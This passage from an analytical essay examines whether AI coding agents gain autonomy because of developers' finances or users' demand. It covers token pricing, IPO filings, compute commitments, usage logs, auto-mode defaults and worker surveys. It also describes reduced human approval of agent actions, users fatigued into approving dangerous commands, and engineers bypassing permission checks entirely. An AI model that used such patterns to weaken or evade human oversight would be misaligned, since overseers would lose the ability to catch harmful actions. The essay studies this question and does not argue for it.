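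OpenAI still depended heavily on investors that year, since its research and development alone cost $19.2 billion, more than its revenue. Anthropic was much closer to covering its own costs in 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion before the listing and still held $131 billion.

Some investors in AI developers also sell them computing. OpenAI paid Microsoft, one of its investors, $17.2 billion in 2025, which was more than OpenAI's revenue. Google owns part of Anthropic and competes with it, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion on Google's cloud. An investor that sells computing can earn more when agents run longer, even if the developer makes no profit on the work, whereas missile makers' shareholders had no comparable reason to want each missile used more often.

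The influence of funding is harder to judge at other large developers because they have other businesses. SpaceX, which also develops AI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June, but it spends money on rockets and satellites too. Google can pay for AI out of its advertising business.

The share of Anthropic's revenue that comes from coding agents is uncertain. In February 2026 Claude Code was bringing in $2.5 billion a year out of Anthropic's $14 billion, or 18%. AI Tool Briefing's *Anthropic's $965B IPO* puts the share at 50 to 60% by the spring but doesn't identify the reporting behind that figure. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code the biggest driver of growth, which could be true with either share.

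More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September, and together they supplied 74% of its revenue. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that nearly half of the company's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Futurum Group cautions in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* that Anthropic reports gross revenue, which makes its sales look larger than those of companies that report net revenue.

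Anthropic's spending commitments give it a strong reason to sell more work. About $447.5 billion falls due before 2031, or roughly $105 billion a year, while its third-quarter revenue was running at $68 billion a year. Customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that enterprise users who don't write code bring in less than $75 a month on average. It would take more than 117 million of them to cover $105 billion a year.

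People have limited time to type requests and read answers, but agents can keep using computing power unattended, so selling their work is an obvious way to pay for the data centers. Anthropic could also raise prices or find more users, and it needs some of the capacity to train its own models. The company therefore has a financial incentive to make its products more autonomous, but this doesn't show that anyone acted on it.

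### How pricing rewards unattended work

Anthropic earned 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from metered use, in which customers pay for each token (a word or part of a word) that a model reads or writes. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. Anthropic therefore receives 4 cents for a question that takes 5,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to answer. If an agent reads 5 million tokens and writes 200,000 while fixing a program, Anthropic receives $24, or 600 times as much.

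When a developer charges by the token, it earns nothing more from a task while the agent waits for permission to continue. If the agent asks at 11 p.m. and its user is asleep, that wait may last until morning. Customers also pay for failed attempts, so the developer can profit from an agent that takes unnecessary steps. But revenue depends on how much work the model does, not on whether a person is involved. A programmer who spends all day going back and forth with a model may use as many tokens as an agent left alone for an hour.

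Customers' budgets limit this reward. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes companies' shock at their AI bills and cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% of which put their cost savings from AI below 10%. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organizations had already cut back because of usage costs. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 costs customers 40% less per task than the previous Opus model, so customers would have to run about 1.7 times as many tasks to bring in the same revenue. A company that only wanted to increase each bill would not have made tasks cheaper, though one that expected lower prices to attract far more work might have.

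A shortage of computing can eliminate the financial reward from extra usage, because the developer has to rent expensive machines to supply it. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term agreements, which cost much more than its long-term contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this was the main reason an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third.

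Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, such as $20 for Claude Pro or $100 to $200 for Max, so every extra hour an agent works costs the developer money, at least until the customer reaches the plan's limit and buys more usage or a bigger plan. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) reports that in April 2026 some users found Claude Code had disappeared from the $20 plan, which Anthropic called a limited test. A company might well run such a test if its heaviest users cost more than they paid.

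Anthropic's decision in August 2026 to make auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans is hard to explain by immediate revenue. Customers on those plans pay mainly fixed fees, and Anthropic was short of computing capacity that quarter. A developer trying to raise that quarter's income would more likely have started with customers who paid for every token. Anthropic may still have expected money later, from subscribers who moved to larger plans or from investors who wanted growth before the listing. Demand from users and competition with OpenAI's Codex would also explain the choice.

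Payment per result moves some of the risk of failure to the developer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer receives $2 for each customer complaint its agent settles. Each attempt costs 50 cents in computing, and the developer can pay a person 40 cents to check it, which raises the success rate to 95%. With the check, the developer earns an average of (0.95 × $2) − $0.90, or $1.00 per complaint. It would earn more by skipping the check once the agent succeeds more than 75% of the time on its own.

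The developer would therefore drop the check while the agent was still failing almost a quarter of customers. A $1 penalty for each unsettled complaint would raise the threshold to about 82%. Payment per result discourages careless autonomy only if the contract covers the failures that matter, and it does nothing about harm to people outside the contract.

### The contractor comparison

These companies differ from a Cold War contractor in ways that affect which of the weapons histories apply to them.

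| | Cold War contractor | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | One main buyer, the Pentagon | Thousands of large customers and millions of small ones |
| Who pays for research | Often the government | Investors and, increasingly, customers |
| Who bears losses | The government took much of the development risk | Shareholders and creditors, along with outsiders whom failures harm |
| Secrecy | Classified designs and decisions | Visible products and prices, private decisions |
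| Who sets the specification | The armed services, often with contractors' help | The developer, though users can change some settings |

Whether buyers can restrain a developer depends mostly on how many buyers there are. Pentagon officials ended the Mark 17 warhead by declining to continue it, and the contractor had no other buyer. No AI customer has that power. Anthropic's five largest customers account for about 25% of its revenue, and none accounts for more than 10%. A large customer that insisted on approval prompts might therefore get them for its own staff, but it would not decide what other customers received.

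Because AI companies have many buyers, it is also easier to separate the effects of funding and demand than it was for MIRV. If investors want products to do more work unattended while customers ask for tighter limits, it should be possible to see which group the developer follows.

Weapons makers and AI companies also differ in who bears their losses. Governments often covered cost overruns for companies that built weapons, whereas Anthropic must pay for much of its computing whether or not it uses it. It is less settled who would pay for harm caused by agents. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers it unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organization using it, and whether contractual limits on liability will hold. The company also says that a severe enough incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Outsiders would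 then bear some of the cost.

AI companies are less secretive than governments. Anyone can open Claude Code and see whether it asks before running a command. But the discussion that led to that default, which could show whether funding influenced it, remains inside Anthropic, and the company has fewer reasons than a government to release it after thirty years.

Kurth's idea about idle production lines fits AI companies better than his idea about bail-outs. A data center that a company must pay for resembles a factory without orders, and metered pricing resembles a repeat order for the same aircraft, because a customer can buy more work from an existing model. Requiring people to approve each step limits how much work a customer can buy, so removing approvals could increase use of a data center even if the model stayed the same. If this pressure is important, developers should loosen their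 limits on autonomy fastest when new computing capacity arrives ahead of demand. Auto mode became the default during a shortage of computing capacity, which is modest evidence that idle capacity didn't cause that change.

The history of guidance systems also applies fairly well to AI. Honeywell's engineers helped write the specification that their product then met, and AI developers have even more room to set their own requirements because they choose the default themselves. Buyers can also disagree, as they did over MIRV. A finance director who sees the bill for an agent may want it to do less work than the programmer who uses it does.

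### Whether the aim or the money came first

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, about two years before it had a commercial product. The charter defined artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI was then a nonprofit funded by donations, so the definition is good evidence that its researchers wanted autonomous systems before they could profit from selling them.

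OpenAI's charter is weaker evidence about products, because a system able to do most jobs might still ask permission before each step. OpenAI also wrote in the charter that it expected to need substantial resources, and it created a for-profit arm the following year. Its founders may have sincerely wanted to build systems that could do most jobs and also known that the prospect of such systems would attract money.

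Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 with a different emphasis. Its first funding round, of $124 million, paid for research into AI that is reliable and "steerable", meaning that people can direct it. A steerable system can also be autonomous, but the goal suggests other priorities. OpenAI and Anthropic both now sell agents that work unattended. Their founding aims alone don't easily explain this convergence. It is easier to explain by something they came to share, such as better models, similar customers, the same investors or competition with each other.

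By 2026 Anthropic was telling investors that it planned to make Claude much more autonomous. According to Franzen, the company intends to give Claude increasingly open-ended assignments, some lasting weeks, and eventually to run millions of copies at once as a "country of geniuses in a data center". Businesses now pay employees to do such work, so the potential market includes a large part of their payroll. Anthropic also told investors that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of autonomous systems.

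Mowshowitz reads the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems take over the work of improving AI. He adds that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. If his reading is right, Anthropic told its investors that competition is a reason to make AI more autonomous, and the financial and competitive explanations are hard to separate even in the company's own account.

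A prospectus is more reliable than most company statements because investors can sue over false ones. The threat of lawsuits also encourages companies to list every conceivable danger, so the warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) is partly legal protection. The prospectus is weaker support for the funding explanation than an earlier document would be, because it became public more than two months after auto mode became the default, when customers were already paying for agents. For work that lasts weeks, however, Anthropic has described the product to investors before most customers can have tried it. If sales of that product disappoint and the company keeps expanding it anyway, the prospectus will be better evidence that investors' expectations were responsible.

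#### Dated targets for automated research

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI met the first target, and the second deadline is more than a year away.

Altman announced these dates on the day OpenAI finished converting into a more conventional company whose investors could hold ordinary shares, so his audience included people deciding whether to buy them. Still, a vaguer promise would have been safer for a company that only wanted to impress investors. Meeting the first date suggests that staff were working toward it, although OpenAI itself decided what counted as an intern.

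Anthropic has mostly offered forecasts rather than targets. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that its co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's essay on self-improving AI, dates the same stage "20XX?". According to the amended prospectus, Anthropic may "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which would trigger extra safety rules. Those rules could slow the company down, so this is a less convenient thing to tell investors than a forecast of success.

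#### Launches around funding rounds

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus. It published its essay on self-improving AI three days later. Fortune (2026) summarized the essay's main figures: Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. The State of Brand, a trade publication, argues that the timing was no coincidence. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* calls the essay "also great marketing".

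Anthropic's claim that its product speeds up its own research was probably good marketing, since shareholders find that attractive. But Anthropic had been making similar claims in early May, and Fortune reports that it was also urging an industrywide pause in AI development, an odd request from a company trying only to raise its share price. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does, which makes the request easier to make.

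The timing of a release is also poor evidence that funding drove it when a company is nearly always raising money. In 2026 Anthropic closed private rounds on 12 February and 28 May, submitted a draft IPO filing on 1 June, filed publicly on 26 October and began trading on 19 November. Of the 334 days from January to November, 264 fell within 45 days of one of these events, so a release on a random date would have had a 79% chance of appearing linked to fundraising.

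Anthropic introduced auto mode in four steps between March and October. Three of them fell within 45 days of a financing event, about as many as chance would produce. The exception was the August step, when the default changed for most subscribers.

Rivalry could explain the launch of coding agents at least as well as funding could. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with a command-line version of Codex in April and a cloud version in May. Two or three months is arguably too short to develop such a product, so OpenAI had probably begun before it saw Claude Code. Claude Code's launch may have affected when OpenAI released Codex more than what it planned to build.

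### What investors can control

Anthropic's outside shareholders have little formal power over its products and could not, for example, force it to reduce approval prompts by voting. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the board. The holders of Anthropic's non-voting shares are mainly business partners.

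Investors can still influence managers who want to sell more shares or pay staff with them. Anthropic's shares, offered at $83, opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and fell to about $95 by the afternoon. Managers who expect swings like that before every set of quarterly results may avoid decisions that slow growth, even if nobody asks them to. Investors also differ in what they want. An early Anthropic investor told Axios that customers' growing awareness of their spending on Claude was a risk worth watching. That risk is a reason to make agents cheaper or more selective.

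No well-known study measures how much investors influence AI developers' product decisions. In the closest case in the financial reporting, OpenAI shelved several expensive side projects, including its video generator Sora, after Altman told staff to concentrate on the chatbot, according to 财联社. Cost may have helped decide which products survived, but the episode did not concern autonomy and provides little evidence about how much permission the surviving products ask for. It would be more useful to compare Anthropic's default settings over the year or two after its listing with those of a developer that had similar models but stayed private.

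## What usage logs show about who extends autonomy

A company's accounts can show why it might want customers to leave its agents alone, but usage logs are better evidence of whether customers were already doing so, because they can record when people approve an action, interrupt the work or turn off approval prompts. The most detailed public study is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published on 18 February 2026. Claude Code still asked for approval by default at the time, so users who let it run without approvals had chosen to do so.

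### What Anthropic measured

In Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions and time each "turn", which runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public interface, which other companies use to build products on its models. A tool call is a single action, such as running code or sending a message. Anthropic could not link these calls into sessions, so it had Claude judge each one from its context.

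The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that the fall came from a doubling of the number of users, which changed the mix of turns, and from people returning from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

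Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. But both figures are averages across users with similar experience, so the people who auto-approve may not be the ones who interrupt. Some experienced users may supervise closely and others hardly at all.

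Companies that build on the public interface decide when their agents must ask permission, so Anthropic's default settings matter less there. About 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The share with a person involved was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Claude's classifications sometimes included human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower. These figures suggest that customers accept less supervision on longer jobs, where approving every step is impractical. However, the data cover a single period, so they can't show whether customers were extending autonomy over time.

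### Why the growth seems to come from users

Turn length rose smoothly rather than jumping whenever Anthropic released a model, which suggests that better models alone don't explain the increase. Anthropic thinks experienced users were learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks, while the product also improved. User demand seems to have driven the increase, since the default still required approval.

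The smooth curve is some evidence that new models aren't the only cause of the growth, but it doesn't show how much came from users' trust and how much from the developer's work on the product. Even the evidence about new models is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which spreads out any sudden jump, and users don't all adopt a new model on the day it appears. Anthropic also writes that the product "improves daily", and many small improvements would produce the same smooth growth as many small decisions by users.

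The rise in auto-approval may partly reflect which users reach high session counts, rather than growing trust in the agent. Anthropic counted only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged about five a day. If 20% of new users auto-approve from the start and are 2.7 times as likely as the others to reach 750 sessions, they will make up 40% of the people who get there, even if nobody changes their habits. Following the same individuals over time would show how much of the rise comes from users changing their habits.

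Auto-approval may reflect fatigue rather than trust. A tired user who manually approves every request also gives the agent more autonomy, without changing any setting. In the developer survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), people who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding were also more likely to say they approved code they did not fully understand. Anthropic's paid testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

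Anthropic also chose what to measure and publish. In its study, the company advises policymakers not to require human approval of every action, a requirement that would have prohibited the default it adopted six months later. To its credit, Anthropic also reports several inconvenient facts, including the fall in turn length after mid-January and Claude's tendency to overestimate human involvement.

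### Logs from outside the company

The newsletter Latent Space pointed out that Anthropic can measure autonomy in ways nobody else can because it has full access to Claude Code's data. Two smaller datasets allow a partial check of those measurements.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code data from corporate customers of Jellyfish, a software analytics firm. The median turn lasted one minute, and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes. Unlike Anthropic, Jellyfish saw a jump with a new model. The longest turns lasted 70 to 100 minutes with Opus 4.6, rose above 150 minutes soon after people began using Opus 4.7, and then settled near 90. The jump may be due more to the first people who tried the model than to the model itself, because early adopters are probably the most ambitious users. The return to about 90 minutes also suggests that users test a new model's limits and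 then return roughly to their earlier habits.

Turn length is a poor measure of autonomy. Jellyfish counts idle time, and some of the longest runs it recorded were agents waiting for automated tests or checking on something every ten minutes. Turns also get shorter when the model writes faster. Anthropic sells a "fast mode" that writes 2.5 times as quickly, so a 45-minute turn spent entirely on writing would take 18 minutes, with no change in how far the user trusted the agent.

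*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them, about 69% of them from Claude Code. The 99.9th-percentile turn lasted almost an hour. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the code that users kept rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. This share measures who wrote the code, which differs from autonomy because a user can dictate every detail of what the agent writes. Even in these sessions, the most common type of user meticulously corrected the agent's work. Across the whole collection, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and objected to or corrected the result in another 45.7%. Developers who volunteer their logs may be unusually careful, or unusually keen on agents, so these levels may not hold for other users.

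Baumann and colleagues also found that agents rarely stop to ask for clarification, while Anthropic found that Claude Code asks more often than users interrupt it. These findings are compatible because users interrupt fewer than a tenth of turns, so Claude Code can ask more often than that and still ask rarely. How often an agent asks depends partly on training, and Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. A developer could therefore make an agent more autonomous by training it to ask less, and the change would not appear in the settings.

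Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude took about five actions per prompt from a novice and about twelve per prompt from an expert. Once Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each of the four steps from novice to expert added only 9% more actions, or about 40% in total, compared with 140% in the raw figures. Much of the raw difference therefore comes from what experts work on and which models they use.

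The June study left out non-interactive sessions, such as those a script starts with nobody at the keyboard. Anthropic says non-interactive sessions are a substantial share of activity. The February figures on turns and approvals also cover only interactive sessions, so both sources miss some of the most autonomous uses of Claude Code.

### What happened to the default

The best evidence for demand pull comes from just before auto mode became the default. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and Anthropic found that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. New users are more likely to keep the original settings, which presumably lowered the share, so some existing users must have been changing their habits. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't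 ask again" for shell commands.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. They seem to have wanted a say in what the agent would do without having to approve each command, which fits the division between planning and execution in the June study.

Three-quarters of interactive sessions still started with the permission checks on, and Anthropic changed the default for those users too. It stopped charging subscribers for the extra computing the classifier uses. It also sent some people who had chosen another mode a one-time message asking whether they wanted to switch. With these steps, Anthropic mildly pushed users toward more autonomy. The independent developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still lets some dangerous commands through.

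Employers can also decide to extend autonomy. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees through centrally managed settings. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because engineers tired of approval prompts were already bypassing the checks entirely. Auto mode was more cautious than what those engineers were doing. The two companies would look the same in a log that only counts sessions without approvals.

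In August the new default did not apply to Enterprise customers or to people who used Claude Code through the public interface. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code now start in auto mode on all plans, beginning with version 2.1.283. In the configuration files, the mode that reviews every action is still called "default".

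The gap between the two changes created something close to a natural experiment. From 14 August, subscribers on the cheaper plans started in auto mode by default, while Enterprise users with access to the same models still started with approvals. If the default had a large effect, unattended work should have risen sharply among the subscribers and much less among Enterprise users. The difference should be small if most people who wanted autonomy had already switched it on. Anthropic has the data to make this comparison and could also count how many subscribers went back to manual approval, a figure missing from its October update on auto mode.

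### How large the deployment overhang is

Anthropic concluded in February that there was a "significant deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people allowed them. Turns had grown longer without a jump at each model release, so existing models could presumably have worked for that long earlier. Anthropic also cited its own staff, whose interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025 while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The intervention figure covers all sessions but the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, so the average session may also have needed less intervention by December.

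METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 is nearly five hours, while the longest turns in the study lasted about 42 minutes. As the study notes, these figures are not comparable, because METR's is based on how long tasks take humans and the other is how long the agent ran.

An overhang exists only if agents would do well with the extra autonomy, and long turns don't show that they would. Baumann and colleagues found that users committed only 59% of the code that agents produced. When the agent wrote nearly everything, the figure was 65%, which could mean that the code was better or that users checked it less. That code introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote. Some users probably give agents more autonomy than the agents can handle while others give them less, so a single figure for the overhang would be misleading.

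Where there is an overhang, meaning a model can handle more autonomy than it is given in practice, a developer can increase autonomy by changing a setting instead of waiting for a better model. A company under financial pressure can do this quickly. But users can also give the model more autonomy themselves, so an overhang is not evidence of who is responsible for the increase.

### The laboratories' own staff

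People who work at AI companies know the tools well and usually don't pay for their own usage, so their logs need to be analyzed separately. OpenAI considers these differences an advantage and, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), uses its employees to represent how people might use agents once cost, access, training and reluctance are no longer major barriers.

In June, Codex produced 99.8% of the text that OpenAI's employees generated with Codex and ChatGPT combined, compared with 63% at other organizations and 16.5% among individuals. These shares exaggerate how many people use agents, because an agent writes far more than a chatbot. At the other organizations, only about 17% of active users used Codex. For the average OpenAI employee, Codex's share of the text was more than 85%, up from less than 10% in August 2025, according to OpenAI's *How agents are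 transforming work* (2026). Removing barriers may explain part of the gap between OpenAI and its customers, but OpenAI's employees also have other reasons to use their company's product.

According to OpenAI's September account of its research staff, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work by mid-August. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than the staff worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Most used agents "more sparingly and hesitantly" than the few who ran many at once (Fortune, 2026), so free access evidently doesn't lead everyone to delegate.

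The hesitation may not last. OpenAI published a second account on 18 November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the median researcher's daily use had reached $2,400 by October, although more expensive models may explain part of the increase. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates the recent growth rate.

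The intervention figures are more informative than the usage figures, because heavier use could mean more supervised work. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents finished without human help rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If they learned to hand over easier tasks, the figures would improve even without better agents.

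People also kept most of the planning. The September account shows that high-level planning remained a minimal part of agents' output, and that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. Researchers evidently still value the agents. In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep them. The trade was hypothetical, so this only roughly indicates how strong demand is.

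### When the builder is also the customer

These employees' wishes are hard to classify as push or pull. An engineer on the Claude Code team who is tired of approving commands and removes the prompt is both the user asking for more autonomy and the developer supplying it. Anthropic's staff had auto mode by default before customers did, which is equally consistent with demand from experienced users and with developers promoting their own way of working.

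Developers' internal use of agents also helps their sales. OpenAI writes in *The work now within reach* that its researchers' work with agents can help improve the models its customers depend on. *How enterprises put AI to work*, also from OpenAI, tells businesses that the habits of OpenAI's own employees show "the potential for deeper usage". If a paying customer reads this and asks for agents that run unattended, the request is real, but the developer helped prompt it.

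OpenAI's heavy internal use is arguably evidence that it isn't interested only in immediate revenue. At $2,400 a day, the median researcher would use about $600,000 of computing at list prices in a working year. If OpenAI could have sold that capacity, it gave up income to speed up its research. Its researchers may want automated research for its own sake, or the company may expect better models to bring in more money later. Codex doesn't settle the matter because OpenAI also sells it.

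Employees who neither build nor sell agents are closer to ordinary customers. OpenAI's engineers had moved most of their AI use to Codex by December 2025, while its lawyers and recruiters did so only around April 2026. If the lawyers had asked for fewer approvals and the product team had then changed the setting, that would be a fairly clear case of demand pull, even inside the company. The lawyers' use of Codex without approvals would not be evidence of such a request if the product team had removed the approvals before they started using it.

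## What workers, buyers and AI researchers say they want

Usage logs can show that a lawyer let an agent run without approvals, but not whether the lawyer wanted it to. Researchers can use surveys to find out what people want, but the results depend heavily on who is surveyed, because the employee who works with an agent, the manager who pays for it and the customer whose complaint it handles may want quite different things.

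### What workers told the Stanford researchers

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, ran the most detailed survey of what workers want. Between January and May 2025, they asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 computer tasks. Workers rated only tasks they had done themselves. They were told to suppose that an AI system could do the whole task, then answered "how much do you want it to do it for you?" on a scale from 1 ("not at all") through 3 ("moderately") to 5 ("entirely"). Before answering, they rated how much they enjoyed the task and how much they would fear for their job.

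For 46.1% of tasks, the average answer was above 3. Only 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6% averaged 2 or less. A score of 3 means that a worker moderately wants the AI to take over, so workers would still hand over many of the tasks that averaged 3 or less, though without much enthusiasm. Resistance was strongest in arts, design and media, where workers favored automation for only 17.1% of tasks. One art director said "No content creation" but welcomed help with tedious parts of the workflow.

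Shao and colleagues also asked how much the worker would have to collaborate with the AI to do the task well. They placed the answers on their Human Agency Scale, which runs in the opposite direction from Feng and colleagues' levels of autonomy, so its lowest level leaves the person with the least to do.

| Level | How the person and the AI share the task |
|---|---|
| H1 | The AI does the task entirely on its own |
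| H2 | The AI needs minimal human input |
| H3 | The two are equal partners and do better together than either would alone |
| H4 | The AI needs human input to succeed |
| H5 | The AI cannot function without continuous human involvement |

Fifty-two AI experts, mostly academics, PhD students and engineers, rated the same tasks. Workers wanted more human involvement than the experts did on 47.5% of tasks, the same amount on 26.9%, and less on the rest. *Future of Work with AI Agents*, the project's website from Stanford SALT Lab, reports that workers chose a level two steps higher than the experts on 16.4% of tasks. Equal partnership was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations.

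Shao and colleagues interpret the 47.5% as a preference for human agency, but the question asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed", not how much they wanted. Someone who would gladly give up a task but thought the AI would do it badly should have answered with a high number. Such distrust was common. Of the workers who voiced fears or other negative feelings about AI, 45% mentioned its accuracy or reliability and 23% mentioned losing their jobs. The gap between workers and experts may therefore partly reflect a disagreement about how good AI was in early 2025, and better models could have narrowed it without changing anyone's preferences.

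Workers also disagreed with one another about the same task. After adjusting for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, Shao and colleagues found a variance of 0.066 between tasks and 1.254 within them. Tasks averaged at most about eight ratings each. Averaging eight ratings reduces the within-task variance to about 0.157, so only 0.066 / (0.066 + 0.157), or roughly 30%, of the spread in task scores comes from real differences between tasks. This has little effect on the overall 46.1%, but it makes the label on any single task unreliable.

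### Whether investment followed workers' wishes

Shao and colleagues combined the workers' wishes with the experts' ratings of what AI could do, and sorted the tasks into four zones.

| Zone | Workers' desire for automation | AI's capability in early 2025 | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Green light" | High | High | 43.1% |
| "Red light" | Low | High | 31.6% |
| "R&D opportunity" | High | Low | 12.7% |
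| "Low priority" | Low | Low | 12.6% |

They then looked at where money was going, using start-ups backed by Y Combinator, an American program that funds very young companies. They used a language model to pick out 1,723 AI companies from the program's list of 5,156 and to match each one, based on its description, to the tasks of its main intended users. Of these matches, 41.0% fell in the two zones where workers' desire for automation was low.

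Shao and colleagues call this a critical mismatch, but the two zones contain 44.2% of all tasks, so start-ups that ignored workers' wishes completely would have put about that share of their matches there. The number of start-ups per task did not differ significantly between zones, and the number of newly funded companies had grown at a similar pace in all four. Investors therefore seem to have been indifferent to what workers wanted, rather than working against it. Even this is uncertain, because unreliable labels would hide a real preference for one zone. Recounting start-ups for only the 238 tasks with the clearest ratings would be a better test.

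Investors would probably also be indifferent to what workers want if they were following demand from buyers. A start-up that automates payroll sells to the head of the department, and the clerk's feelings about the task may never come up. To separate the effect of funding from that of buyer demand, the study would have needed data on which tasks managers would pay to automate.

The start-up data have other limits. The language model classified products by who would use them, not by how much they would do unsupervised, so a drafting assistant counts the same as an agent that works overnight. Companies also count equally regardless of size. Finally, the data use a single accelerator to represent all investment, which leaves out the tens of billions of dollars that went to Anthropic and OpenAI.

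Research papers seemed to follow workers' wishes more closely, but this finding rests on matching that looks far too generous. Shao and colleagues matched 1,222 papers on AI agents to the same tasks and found them concentrated in the "R&D opportunity" zone, where workers wanted automation that AI could not yet provide. If that is right, researchers who choose their own topics may serve workers better than investors do. However, the model linked 1,169 of the papers to a single task, in which research scientists use their expertise to create or apply new technology, and that describes almost any technical paper. It also linked 1,109 to revising and repairing existing computer programs, but nine in ten papers on agents can hardly be about that. A few broad tasks like these could have produced the whole pattern.

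A later comparison, however, gives a reason not to assume that research serves workers by default. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) matched the questions in OLMES, a standard set of tests for language models, to broad work activities that the Stanford workers had rated. Only 6% of the weight fell on activities where workers welcomed both automation and assistance, while 27 to 29% fell on valuable activities where they wanted little or no AI. Test questions are a rough guide to what researchers care about, though, and one of the activities, "getting information", is very broad. *JobBench* (2026) is meant to correct the imbalance, with 130 test tasks based on duties that workers most wanted to delegate.

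The Stanford SALT Lab's website lists follow-up work such as JobBench but no second round of the survey. The experts' half of the data is now badly out of date because models can complete much longer tasks than in spring 2025. Many tasks will have moved out of the two low-capability zones. It is harder to guess how workers' wishes have changed.

Newer surveys are smaller. For *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 workers about 171 tasks. Workers more often associated creativity, happiness and freedom with the tasks that, judging by patents, AI could take over or speed up. This counts against the common view that automation mainly targets routine work. They also surveyed 197 developers, who favored polite and imaginative systems, while workers preferred straightforward and practical ones. The developers were engineers and researchers recruited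 online, so their answers are weak evidence of the views of the people who set the defaults at Anthropic or OpenAI.

### What buyers say they are paying for

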